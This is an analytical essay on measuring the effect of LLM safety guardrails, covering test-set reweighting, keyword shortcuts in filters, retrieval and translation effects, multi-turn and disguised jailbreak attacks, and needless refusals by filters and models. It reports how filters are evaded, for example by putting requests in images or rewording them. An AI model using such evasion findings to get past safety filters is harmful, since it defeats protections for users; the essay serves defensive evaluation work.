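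The paper's best-known result comes from its first study, which used Llama 3.3. Giving the safety text to all ten characters lowered the index in English (g = −1.84) but raised it in Japanese (g = +0.77, p = 0.038). Neither of the other models showed this reversal. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the methods section says the first was exploratory and that the reversal was unexpected.

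The manipulation check for Llama is also in doubt. According to the main text, the safety text increased protective language in Japanese by a factor of 1.63, but the supplement gives 1.02. The supplement's averages, 263.7 and 258.2, support the lower figure, which would mean that the check failed in the condition that produced the backfire. Fukui also points out that the safety text was in English even when the characters spoke Japanese, so the language mismatch might explain the result. Testing that would require another arm with the safety text in Japanese, which none of the four studies included.

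## How the choice of test prompts changes the answer

A guardrail's measured effect is an average over the test prompts, so it applies only to prompts of that kind. In the invented test, the guardrail gained 15 points on harmful prompts and lost 3.5 on ordinary ones. The net gain of 0.2 points depended on the tester's decision to make 200 of the 1,000 prompts harmful.

### Reweighting to expected traffic

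Suppose a share h of a service's prompts is harmful, and the guardrail performs on each kind of prompt as it did in the test. Its net effect on that service, in percentage points, is

net effect = 15h − 3.5(1 − h) = 18.5h − 3.5

The net effect is zero when h, the share of prompts that are harmful, is 3.5 ÷ 18.5, or about 19%, just under the share in the test. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the net effect is −3.3 percentage points. Out of 100,000 prompts, the guardrail would repair 150 outputs and spoil 3,465.

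If a harmful answer is w times as bad as a needless refusal, the guardrail breaks even when

w = 3.5(1 − h) ÷ 15h

| Harmful share of traffic | Net effect, both errors equal | Weight on a harmful answer at which the guardrail breaks even |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | +0.2 points | 0.9 |
| 5% | −2.6 points | 4.4 |
| 1% | −3.3 points | 23 |
| 0.05% | −3.5 points | 470 |

A developer who thinks one harmful answer is as bad as 100 needless refusals should use this guardrail if 1% of traffic is harmful, but not if 0.05% is.

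Shares that small are realistic for some risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of these people need help and aren't misusing the model, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter that looks for their messages. If the filter catches 90% of messages that make up 0.05% of traffic and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will correctly flag 45 of every 100,000 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000.

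A random sample of 1,000 prompts from a service with 1% harmful traffic would contain about ten harmful ones, which is too few to measure anything. Testers are therefore right to include many more, provided they analyse the groups separately and reweight the results. The standard error of the reweighted effect is

SE = √[h² × SE_harmful² + (1 − h)² × SE_ordinary²]

If 1% of traffic is harmful, the 95% interval for the invented test is −4.6 to −2.1 points. So if the two errors count equally, the guardrail would make this service worse overall. The same 2,000 outputs gave an uncertain result when they were unweighted.

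### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Test sets also tend to contain unusually difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around cases that existing models handled poorly and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Choosing prompts because the model failed on them can also bias a comparison. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a misaligned reply to any prompt. A tester runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 or so that got misaligned replies, and runs those again with a guardrail that does nothing. About 90 of them will now get an aligned reply, and the guardrail will seem to have repaired 90% of failures. To avoid this, the tester should discard the replies used to choose the prompts, then run the chosen prompts again both with and without the guardrail.

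Fresh runs remove only the chance part of the bias. If somebody wrote the prompts to exploit one model's weaknesses, almost any different system will look better on them. OpenAI designed its own jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, and it says those models' lower scores are to be expected.

OpenAI's 2025 figures show how one model update performed on both difficult conversations and ordinary traffic. The table gives the fall in the rate of replies that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standard.

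| Subject | Difficult test conversations | Recent traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 94% | 80% |

Two of the improvements look much larger on the difficult conversations. The comparisons are rough, because OpenAI calls its traffic estimates provisional and the self-harm figure for traffic also reflects other new safeguards. The update also changed the model itself, so the figures don't measure the effect of a guardrail.

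### Counterfactual prompt pairs

A counterfactual prompt pair consists of two prompts that differ in only one feature. A filter's verdict should change if the prompts differ in the purpose of the request, but not if they differ only in wording. Testers can use such pairs to find out whether a guardrail responds to meaning or to surface cues.

The safe prompts in XSTest show why this is necessary. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) quotes one of them, "how to kill a Python process?", which is an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety filter, uses a stricter method to build training pairs. It matches each harmful prompt with a benign one written to keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but with a legitimate purpose.

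Testers should count a pair of harmful and benign prompts as correct only if the filter classifies both correctly. A filter that reacts only to words the two prompts share will block both or allow both, so it will be right on half of the prompts but none of the pairs. Even a filter that is right on 80% of the harmful prompts and 80% of the benign ones could be right on both prompts in only 60% of the pairs.

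*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to three versions of each task, one benign, one malicious and one that could be either. Models that seemed safe on average often failed on some version of a task, and rewording the ambiguous requests easily changed the models' responses.

It is hard to write two prompts that differ in only one respect. In HaloGuard's pairs, each benign prompt cites four to six real laws, cases or similar references, and ends by stating that the answer must not give operational detail. The developers argue that a filter can tell the two halves apart only by intent, but it could also learn to look for citations and disclaimers. For *Membrane* (2026), a defence for AI agents, a language model wrote the benign counterparts missing from one collection, which risks giving them all a recognisable style. A tester can check for such giveaways by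 seeing whether a simple word-counting program can separate the halves.

Paired prompts can also keep the request the same and vary the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users, followed by sensitive requests. GPT-3.5 refused conservative-leaning political requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. For liberal-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones.

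These gaps are probably larger than they would be for political requests in general, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that were sensitive to the user, meaning the model had refused them for some but not all of 22 trial users. They also found that two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for dangerous or illegal information. A tester should therefore test several versions of each change before attributing a difference to the feature itself.

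### Keyword shortcuts in filters

In the training data of the filter WildGuard, safe prompts are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, a paper at the LLMSec workshop, investigated whether filters had learned this pattern instead of learning to recognise harm. They scored the association between each word w and label y by its local mutual information:

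LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) ÷ p(y)]

A word gets a high score if it is common and appears with one label much more often than chance would predict.

The researchers then made meaningless strings from the 100 words most associated with the harmful label. A filter that responds to meaning should have passed them all. WildGuard and another filter, NemoGuard, generally rejected more strings as the number of these words increased, and rejected more of them than strings of random words. Keywords could also lead the filters to accept harmful requests. When the researchers changed the mix of keywords around 683 such requests without altering the requests, WildGuard wrongly accepted up to 20 and NemoGuard up to 135.

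Few users send meaningless strings, so the results on six public test collections are more relevant to ordinary use. These are the F1 scores of three of the six filters tested, out of 100:

| Collection | WildGuard | NemoGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardTest | 88.7 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
| XSTest | 94.8 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 72.4 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| ToxicChat | 70.5 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
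| OR-Bench | 56.9 | 61.9 | 76.9 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| Simple average | 77.4 | 78.6 | 77.5 |

Each of these filters scored highest on two collections, so any of the three developers could publish a test in which its own filter came first. The three filters' averages are nearly equal. WildGuard ranks first in the averages that Tasawong and colleagues calculated, but those combine two different ways of averaging.

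On XSTest, 98.4% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged were harmful, compared with 39.9% on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the difference to keywords. Words associated with the safe label make up 29.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, close to the 33.0% in WildGuard's training data, but only 14.6% of those in OR-Bench.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for JailbreakBench's safe prompts is 3.7%, and 68.8% of WildGuard's flags there were correct. OR-Bench's safe prompts are designed to be difficult, and the share of correct flags also depends on how many harmful prompts a collection contains.

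Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroyed its meaning but kept its keywords, and subtracted part of WildGuard's response to the shuffled text from its response to the original. Correcting for the harmful keywords raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. The filter flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones, without getting better at recognising intent.

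### Documents added to the prompt

Many services search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a filter's verdict. Five filters classified each of 6,795 harmful queries, first on its own and then with five Wikipedia passages added. The verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the flips were from right to wrong.

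To test output filters, the researchers had eight models write 54,179 replies. Each filter judged the same reply with and without the documents in view, and the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were from right to wrong.

When the researchers repeated the input test with 1,569 safe queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips were from right to wrong. The researchers suggest that encyclopaedia text pushes filters towards a verdict of "safe", so they miss more harmful queries but also pass more safe ones that they had wrongly blocked. The same documents can therefore make a filter look worse or better, depending on the mix of queries. The output filters did not show this reversal. In a small sample of their flips on safe queries, 62% were still from right to wrong.

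The choice of queries also affected which filter looked most stable. Of the filters tested, Llama Guard 4 flipped most often on harmful queries, at 24%, and least often on safe ones. Instructing the input filters to ignore the documents reduced the flip rate for three of the five, but increased the proportion of flips that were for the worse for four of the five. A developer who tracked only the flip rate could mistake the instruction for an improvement.

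### Translated requests

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger of the company Kontext tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. They ran the guards on 1,220 actions with fixed labels, translating only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They also reworded the request in English in six ways and included a placebo condition that changed only the spacing.

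Even at temperature zero, the placebo changed between 0% and 12.7% of a guard's verdicts. The researchers subtracted each guard's placebo rate from its other flip rates. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts beyond the placebo rate, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. English rewording added at most 1.4 points for any of the general-purpose models. Subtracting disagreement rates can conceal real changes, as explained earlier, so the changes in the error rates are more informative:

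| Guard | Safe actions blocked in English | Change in German | Change in Amharic | Unsafe actions caught in English | Change in German | Change in Amharic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +5.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 | 91.8% | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

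An English-only test would have missed how translation changed the guards' errors. After translation, one Nemotron guard blocked more safe actions and the other missed more unsafe ones, while ShieldAgent, which blocked far too much in English, improved.

Gemini's perfect stability doesn't show whether it understands a request in Amharic. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran Gemini without showing it the user's request, and its verdicts matched the ones it gave with the request on all 3,660 comparisons. The record of the agent's earlier steps contained enough information to judge the actions.

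The 1,220 actions came from only 58 user requests, and a few of these requests caused much of the change. When the researchers translated one request about hotels in Paris into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the associated actions to 92%. The published confidence intervals group the actions by agent run, not by request, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the intervals too narrow. They used Gemini to write the translations, and nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic.

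### Conversations of several turns

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. The guardrail was a short safety instruction in the system prompt. For 43 harmful aims, the researchers wrote 172 single requests and 86 conversations in which the user pursued one of these aims over four turns. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's responses materially advanced the aim.

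| Agent | Attack success, single request, off → on | Reduction | Attack success, four turns, off → on | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% → 37.2% | 39.5 points | 79.1% → 58.1% | 21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% → 23.8% | 9.9 points | 53.5% → 44.2% | 9.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% → 14.5% | 25.6 points | 62.8% → 34.9% | 27.9 points |

With the guardrail on, attack success was about 20 percentage points higher in the conversations for every agent. For Claude and GPT, it rose by about as much with the guardrail off, so the rise alone does not show that the guardrail had weakened. Only Qwen's guardrail effect clearly shrank in percentage points. But in conversations, the guardrail prevented a smaller proportion of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded for all three agents. For GPT, that proportion fell from 64% to 44%.

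Part of the rise may come from giving the user four chances instead of one. If GPT had a 14.5% risk of failing at each turn and the turns were independent, it would fail in 47% of four-turn conversations, more than the 34.9% observed. But real turns aren't independent, and the user may ask for less in an early message than in a single request. The experiment measures the total risk of a conversation, but not how much of that risk comes from the accumulated context.

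An and colleagues also compared requests that stated the harmful aim with requests that left it unstated. When the aim was stated, the guardrail reduced attack success by 43.0 percentage points for Qwen, 13.9 for Claude and 29.1 for GPT. When it was unstated, the reductions were 36.0, 5.8 and 22.1 points. The difference is only six or seven requests out of 86 for each agent, but the reduction was larger for all three when the aim was stated. A test that used only requests with a stated aim would probably overstate the guardrail's benefit.

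There is less evidence on needless refusals. With the guardrail on, Qwen refused none of the 23 harmless scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. If 1% of traffic were harmful and both kinds of error counted equally, a 0.4-point increase in needless refusals would cancel Qwen's 39.5-point gain on single requests.

### Reporting the result

Anyone who publishes a guardrail effect should state which population of prompts it describes. That means saying where the prompts came from, how the tester selected them, and which languages, conversation lengths and added documents they include, as well as whether any contain images. The report should then give the effect and its interval for each important subgroup, and combine them using the shares expected in use:

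expected effect = sum over subgroups of (share of expected traffic × effect in that subgroup)

Developers who don't know those shares can publish results for a range of them. Subgroup results should still appear next to the total, because a small group barely affects it. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of requests for misinformation, one filter flagged fewer than 10% of prompts in Igbo, while the rate in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. A service with few Igbo speakers could score well overall while giving them little protection.

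Reweighting can't correct for differences within a subgroup. The Jev filter described earlier gave AdvBench's harmful prompts much higher harm scores on average than it gave XSTest's. As *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* warns, a threshold that works well on AdvBench may therefore offer less protection against other harmful requests.

Filters may also do unusually well on published prompts that resemble their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten filters and found that the best choice depended on the metric, and that one filter excelled on known attack patterns. It recommends testing on prompts that the filter's developers haven't seen.

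Companies can get closer to real traffic by replaying it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* had a new model continue past conversations and used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the released model's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the forecasts got the trend in errors right 92% of the time. To test a guardrail, the tester could replay each conversation with it on and off. Rare events would still be scarce in the replay, and OpenAI considers targeted tests better for severe but rare risks.

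## Separating the guardrail's work from the model's own refusals

A filter can sort harmful prompts from harmless ones very well and still prevent little harm, because a model with safety training refuses many harmful requests on its own. The filter prevents harm only when it blocks a harmful request that the model would have answered.

### Accuracy and effect

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model that answers 5 of them. A filter blocks 90 of the 100, including only 2 of the 5 that the model would have answered. Harmful answers fall from 5 to 3. The other 88 blocked requests are ones the model would have refused anyway.

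Someone who knew only the two overall rates might multiply them and expect the filter to prevent 4.5 harmful answers (90% of 5). That would be right if the filter were equally likely to catch a request whether or not the model would answer it. But filters and models learn from similar examples of harmful text, so an unusual request may get past both. The calculation needs the filter's catch rate on the requests that matter:

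harmful answers prevented = share of harmful requests the model answers × share of those the filter catches

In the example, this is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The first factor is the headroom, here 5 harmful answers in 100.

A much less accurate filter could do better. Filter B below catches only 10 of the 100 requests, but those 10 include 4 of the 5 that the model would have answered.

| Per 100 harmful requests | Filter A | Filter B |
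|---|---:|---:|
| Requests the filter blocks | 90 | 10 |
| Blocks on requests the model would have answered | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful answers that remain | 3 | 1 |
| Refusals by the model itself | 7 | 89 |

To fill in such a table, the tester has to run the base model on every prompt, harmful or harmless, including those the filter blocks. For example, if a filter blocks 10 of 100 harmless prompts and the model would have refused 4 of those 10 anyway, the filter adds only 6 needless refusals.

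Many benchmarks score filters without a model behind them. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 guardrail models label text as safe or unsafe. The text consisted of 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, responses written by four language models, and the reasoning that preceded those responses. PolyGuard-8B did best on the prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.11% of the safe ones. Like filter A, it caught about 90% of unsafe prompts. If it were placed in front of a model that answers 5% of unsafe prompts, it could prevent all of the harmful answers or none of them, because that 5% could fall entirely among the prompts it catches or entirely among those it misses.

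The scores on responses are closer to a measure of effect, since a model actually wrote each unsafe response. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.60% of the unsafe responses. However, two of the four models had their refusal behaviour suppressed, so many of these responses probably wouldn't have come from a safety-trained model. Because the collection has labels for both prompts and responses, a tester could also work out how many of each model's unsafe responses came from prompts that a given filter missed.

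Operators of live systems often start with only a count of blocks. According to *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, block rates do not estimate false-positive or false-negative rates, because those require labelled examples. Even with labels, the operator would need to know what the model does without the filter.

### Counting who refused

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a guarded system's refusals divide between the filter and the model. The models accept both text and images, but the main filter, WildGuard, reads only text. The model never receives a prompt that WildGuard blocks, so each refusal comes from either the filter or the model, not both.

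The researchers counted a reply as a block only if it exactly matched the filter's fixed refusal message. A search for replies that merely resembled the message would have included some of the model's own refusals. For the other replies, they used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the model had refused, and judging the same replies again changed the counts by no more than 1 in 100. With B blocks by the filter and M refusals by the model,

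guardrail share = B ÷ (B + M)

Testers normally store the replies anyway, so they can calculate the share for old experiments without running the model again.

Zhang and colleagues calculated it for InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, using 100 harmful requests at a time from HarmBench, a public collection. In some tests they disguised the requests, using two methods.

| What WildGuard read | WildGuard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail share |
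|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Only the first two settings can occur in real use, because a filter that receives a disguised request has no access to the plain version. Published results often omit what the filter read, so readers might not be able to tell which of the three settings a study used.

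The three settings differed in more than what the filter read, which Zhang and colleagues present as the only difference. Requests were disguised in two of the settings but not in the one that used images. A cleaner comparison is between plain requests in text and the same requests in images. WildGuard blocked all 100 in text and none in images.

The middle figure also depends on what counts as a refusal. The researchers counted replies that began with a refusal and then partly answered the request as refusals by the model, although a second judge labelled them harmful. With one of the disguises, these made up 13 or 14 of every 100 replies. Excluding them raises the guardrail's share of refusals for that disguise from about 45% to 57%.

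The researchers came up with this analysis after collecting their first data. They then registered its two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model, filter and setting, and both held. When they repeated the data collection for the disguised requests, the counts were almost the same.

An outside auditor usually doesn't know the filter's exact message and has to infer whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, inferred this from the wording and timing of replies and the accompanying technical information. Their method distinguished filter blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98% on new prompts. They developed it for security testers who simulate attacks, but an auditor could use it to estimate the guardrail's share of refusals. It doesn't show how the model would have responded to a blocked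 prompt.

### Why the share is not the effect

The guardrail share describes a single run with the guardrail on, whereas the guardrail effect also requires a run with it off. Zhang and colleagues did both, so their data give both figures:

| Filter and requests | Model | Blocks | Guardrail share | Attack success, off → on | Reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard, first disguise | InternVL3 | 28 | 45% | 57% → 48% | 9 points |
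| WildGuard, second disguise | InternVL3 | 30 | 41% | 39% → 25% | 14 points |
| WildGuard, first disguise | Pixtral | 28 | 44% | 60% → 44% | 16 points |
| WildGuard, second disguise | Pixtral | 30 | 41% | 51% → 31% | 20 points |
| Llama Guard 3, no disguise | InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% → 5% | 0 points |
| Llama Guard 3, no disguise | Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% → 9% | 36 points |

Of the four WildGuard results, the one with the largest share also has the smallest reduction in attack success, the only reduction that is not significant under McNemar's test. In that case, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests, but attack success fell by only 9 points. If the model treated the other 72 requests the same way in both runs, about 19 of the blocked requests would not have led to a harmful answer.

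The two Llama Guard results show that a filter's benefit depends on headroom, the number of harmful requests the model would not refuse on its own. The filter blocked the same 81 requests in front of both models, and its share was similar. But InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 requests without the filter, while Pixtral refused only 14, so the filter prevented a lot of harm on Pixtral and none on InternVL3.

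InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 requests without the filter, and to 5 of the 19 that got past it. If the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's, all five would be among those 19 less than once in 6,000 times. The filter and the model seem to have missed the same requests, as in the invented example, although differences between runs may have affected one or two. Pixtral showed no such overlap. It gave harmful answers to 9 of the 19 requests that got past the filter (47%), close to its rate of 45% without the filter.

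How much harm a guardrail can prevent also depends on the requests. InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests but to 39% or 57% of disguised ones. As a result, WildGuard prevented more harm by blocking 28 to 30 disguised requests than Llama Guard did by blocking 81 plain ones.

Zhang and colleagues state that the guardrail's share measures how much of the system's refusing it does, not how much harm it prevents. A block counts in full towards the share even if the model would have refused the same request. The share is most informative at zero, because a blocking filter that blocks nothing can't have prevented anything. A high share shows only that the filter acted before the model could.

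This method works only for filters that block. When the guardrail is an instruction in the system prompt, the model writes every refusal, so the guardrail's share would always be zero. With several filters in a row, the count credits whichever one blocks first, and dividing the credit fairly requires further runs.

### Testing a defence on text it would never receive

WildGuard's share of 99% came from a mistake that evaluators can easily make. A program that tests defences against disguised requests often has two versions of each request, the plain one from the benchmark and the disguised one that the model receives. If the program gives the defence the plain version, it doesn't test whether the defence can handle the disguise.

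Zhang and colleagues measured how much this overstated the benefit of three kinds of defence, using two models and two disguises. WildGuard blocks prompts. ECSO has the model check its own reply and, if it judges the reply harmful, answer again without the image. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the prompt several times and chooses among the replies by majority vote.

| Defence | Attack success when given the plain request | Attack success when given the request as sent | Overstatement |
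|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 1% | 25–48% | 24 to 47 points |
| ECSO | 12–35% | 43–52% | 12 to 36 points |
| SemanticSmooth | 3–49% | 2–47% | −3 to −1 points |

Mistakenly using the plain request made WildGuard seem to reduce attack success by 38 to 59 points compared with the undefended model. With the disguised request, as sent, the reduction was 9 to 20 points. ECSO appeared to work only with the plain request, where it reduced attack success by 8 to 38 points. With the request as sent, its results ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was significant. SemanticSmooth's results barely changed, because it generates its candidate replies from the disguised request in either case.

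A fourth defence, SAGE, puts safety instructions around the prompt itself. It has no separate copy of the request to replace, so the error can't arise.

The largest overstatement was for ECSO on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ECSO acts only when a prompt includes an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated one. Compared with the plain request without the image, ECSO appeared to reduce attack success by 63 points, from 68% to 5%. Compared with the request as sent, image included, the reduction was 3 points and not significant. The researchers had collected the two results on different days, so they reran four of the hosted-model comparisons with both versions of the request in the same campaign. The overstatement was then 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 before. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, using the plain request slightly understated ECSO's effect.

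#### A prediction that failed

The researchers had registered a prediction that the plain request would matter most in the ECSO step where the model judges whether its first reply is harmful, because that step determines whether the defence acts. They tested this by giving the plain request to one step at a time.

It had no significant effect in the judging step, where it changed attack success by at most 4 points, or in the step that describes the image. But in the step that writes the new answer, it reduced attack success by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral with the first disguise. With the second disguise, no single step had a significant effect.

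So the plain request replaced a disguised one in the final question to the model, which the model could then more easily recognise as harmful and refuse. It did not make ECSO noticeably better at recognising harm. Someone reading only a results table would credit ECSO with refusals that came largely from the model's own training.

#### How common the error is

The researchers traced their own error to the program's design, which kept only one field for the request. They also examined the code of four other projects and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions next to each other without marking which is which. One project keeps them in separate, documented fields, as the researchers recommend. They found no published result that the error had inflated, so the audit shows that the mistake is easy to make but doesn't show that it is widespread.

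They also claim only that the ranking of the defences is reliable, not the size of each overstatement. When they repeated the main experiment, the typical change was 3 points, but one ECSO figure fell from 23 to 10. Four model judges agreed on the direction of the main ECSO results, although the attack success rates they measured differed by a factor of two to four. No test included an attacker who adapts to the defence.

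### Blocks and refusals on harmless requests

WildGuard blocked none of the requests sent in images, which could look like poor judgment. To check, Zhang and colleagues also sent 100 harmless requests written to look harmful and 100 ordinary ones, first as text and then in images. GuardReasoner-VL is a filter that reads both text and images.

| Filter | Location of request | Harmful, blocked | Harmless but alarming, blocked | Ordinary, blocked |
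|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text filters blocked nothing in images because they never received the images. A more accurate text filter would have the same problem. GuardReasoner-VL, which can process images, reduced attack success on Pixtral from 60% to 2% for requests in images, but it also blocked most of the harmless requests that looked alarming. These figures don't predict how often the filters would block real users, because the filters were tested with only one model and block rates differed greatly between the two sets of harmless requests.

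The model's own needless refusals complicate the comparison further. Without a guardrail, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% of a separate set of harmless prompts, and 79% when the researchers attached an unrelated image. With both ECSO and the image, it refused 81%. Someone who tested only the guarded system might blame ECSO for all these refusals, although nearly as many occurred without it.

SAGE's instructions had opposite effects on different models. On the three Gemini models, SAGE combined with an unrelated image reduced attack success to between 0% and 8%, but the models refused 74% to 100% of harmless prompts. When prompts included the image, SAGE lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's needless refusals from 63% to 23%.

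### Interventions and harm in household robots

For a model that controls a robot, a tester can compare the guardrail's interventions with physical results. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran six guardrails in a household simulator, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions. It tested 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that could start a fire, under five kinds of attack.

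They report the bypass rate, which is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate, which is the share in which the harm happens in the simulator. The table averages results over the five attacks and, in place of the bypass rate, gives the share of unsafe episodes in which each guardrail intervened (100% minus the bypass rate). For EMBGuard and Llama Guard, it shows the versions that check the text of the instruction before planning begins.

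| Guardrail | Episodes with an intervention | Episodes ending in harm | Reduction in harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 47.7% | – |
| RoboSafe | 92.8% | 5.8% | 42.0 points |
| MADRA | 77.9% | 13.4% | 34.3 points |
| EMBGuard | 66.9% | 19.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 60.0% | 20.1% | 27.6 points |
| AgentSpec | 19.5% | 35.6% | 12.2 points |
| RoboGuard | 18.0% | 23.9% | 23.9 points |

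AgentSpec and RoboGuard intervened about equally often, but RoboGuard reduced harm twice as much. Its reduction in harm was larger than its intervention rate. Because each intervention can prevent harm in at most one episode, interventions alone shouldn't be able to produce that result. The same was true for each of the five attacks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for revision. But a revision seems to count as an intervention under their definition. Perhaps some revisions are missing from the log, or RoboGuard influences the plans in another way. A developer who ranked the guardrails by interventions alone would put RoboGuard last, although it prevented almost as much harm as Llama Guard.

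A guardrail can also intervene too late. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, when earlier actions may already have done damage. Under one attack, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 4.01% of episodes, but 4.35% ended in harm, so some episodes ended in harm even though it intervened.

Without a guardrail, about 52% of the attacks caused no harm, but the model's refusals may explain only part of that figure. The unguarded robot completed 64.77% of safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it couldn't carry out the instructions. If the robot were more capable, more attacks would cause harm without a guardrail, and the same guardrail might then prevent more harm even if it were no more accurate.

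RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intercepted 91.00% of safe tasks, almost the same as its 92.8% intervention rate on attacks. The robot completed only 11.33% of safe tasks with RoboSafe in place. Llama Guard intervened in 60.0% of attacks and intercepted only 2.68% of safe tasks, so it was much better at distinguishing attacks from safe tasks.

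## Finding which of several guardrails helps

A service often has several guardrails, and a test that switches them all on and off together can't show which ones are worth keeping. Suppose a tester runs the same prompts through every combination of two guardrails, A and B, and gets these shares of aligned outputs:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---:|---:|
| A off | 80% | 85% |
| A on | 86% | 86% |

Together the guardrails gain 6 points. The share of that gain that belongs to each one depends on how the tester divides it:

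| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add each one alone to the base model | 6 | 5 |
| Add A first, then B | 6 | 0 |
| Add B first, then A | 1 | 5 |
| Remove each one from the full system | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average gain from adding a component, taken over all possible orders. Two guardrails can be added in two orders, so A gets (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points and B gets (0 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5. Shapley credits always add up to the total gain, which is 6 points here. Crediting each guardrail with the gain from adding it alone would give a total of 11, and crediting each with the loss from removing it would give 1. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the Shapley value to measure how much each attack contributes to a system's safety when developers build its defence from a set of known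 attacks.

A Shapley credit is less useful for deciding which guardrails to keep. B's credit of 2.5 points might persuade a developer to keep paying for it, although removing it alone would lose no points. A developer who can afford only one guardrail should compare the gains from adding each alone. One who already runs both should compare the losses from removing each, and remove only one at a time. Removing either guardrail loses little or nothing while the other is running, but removing both loses all 6 points.

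The interaction measures how far the two gains fail to add up:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 86 − 86 − 85 + 80 = −5 points

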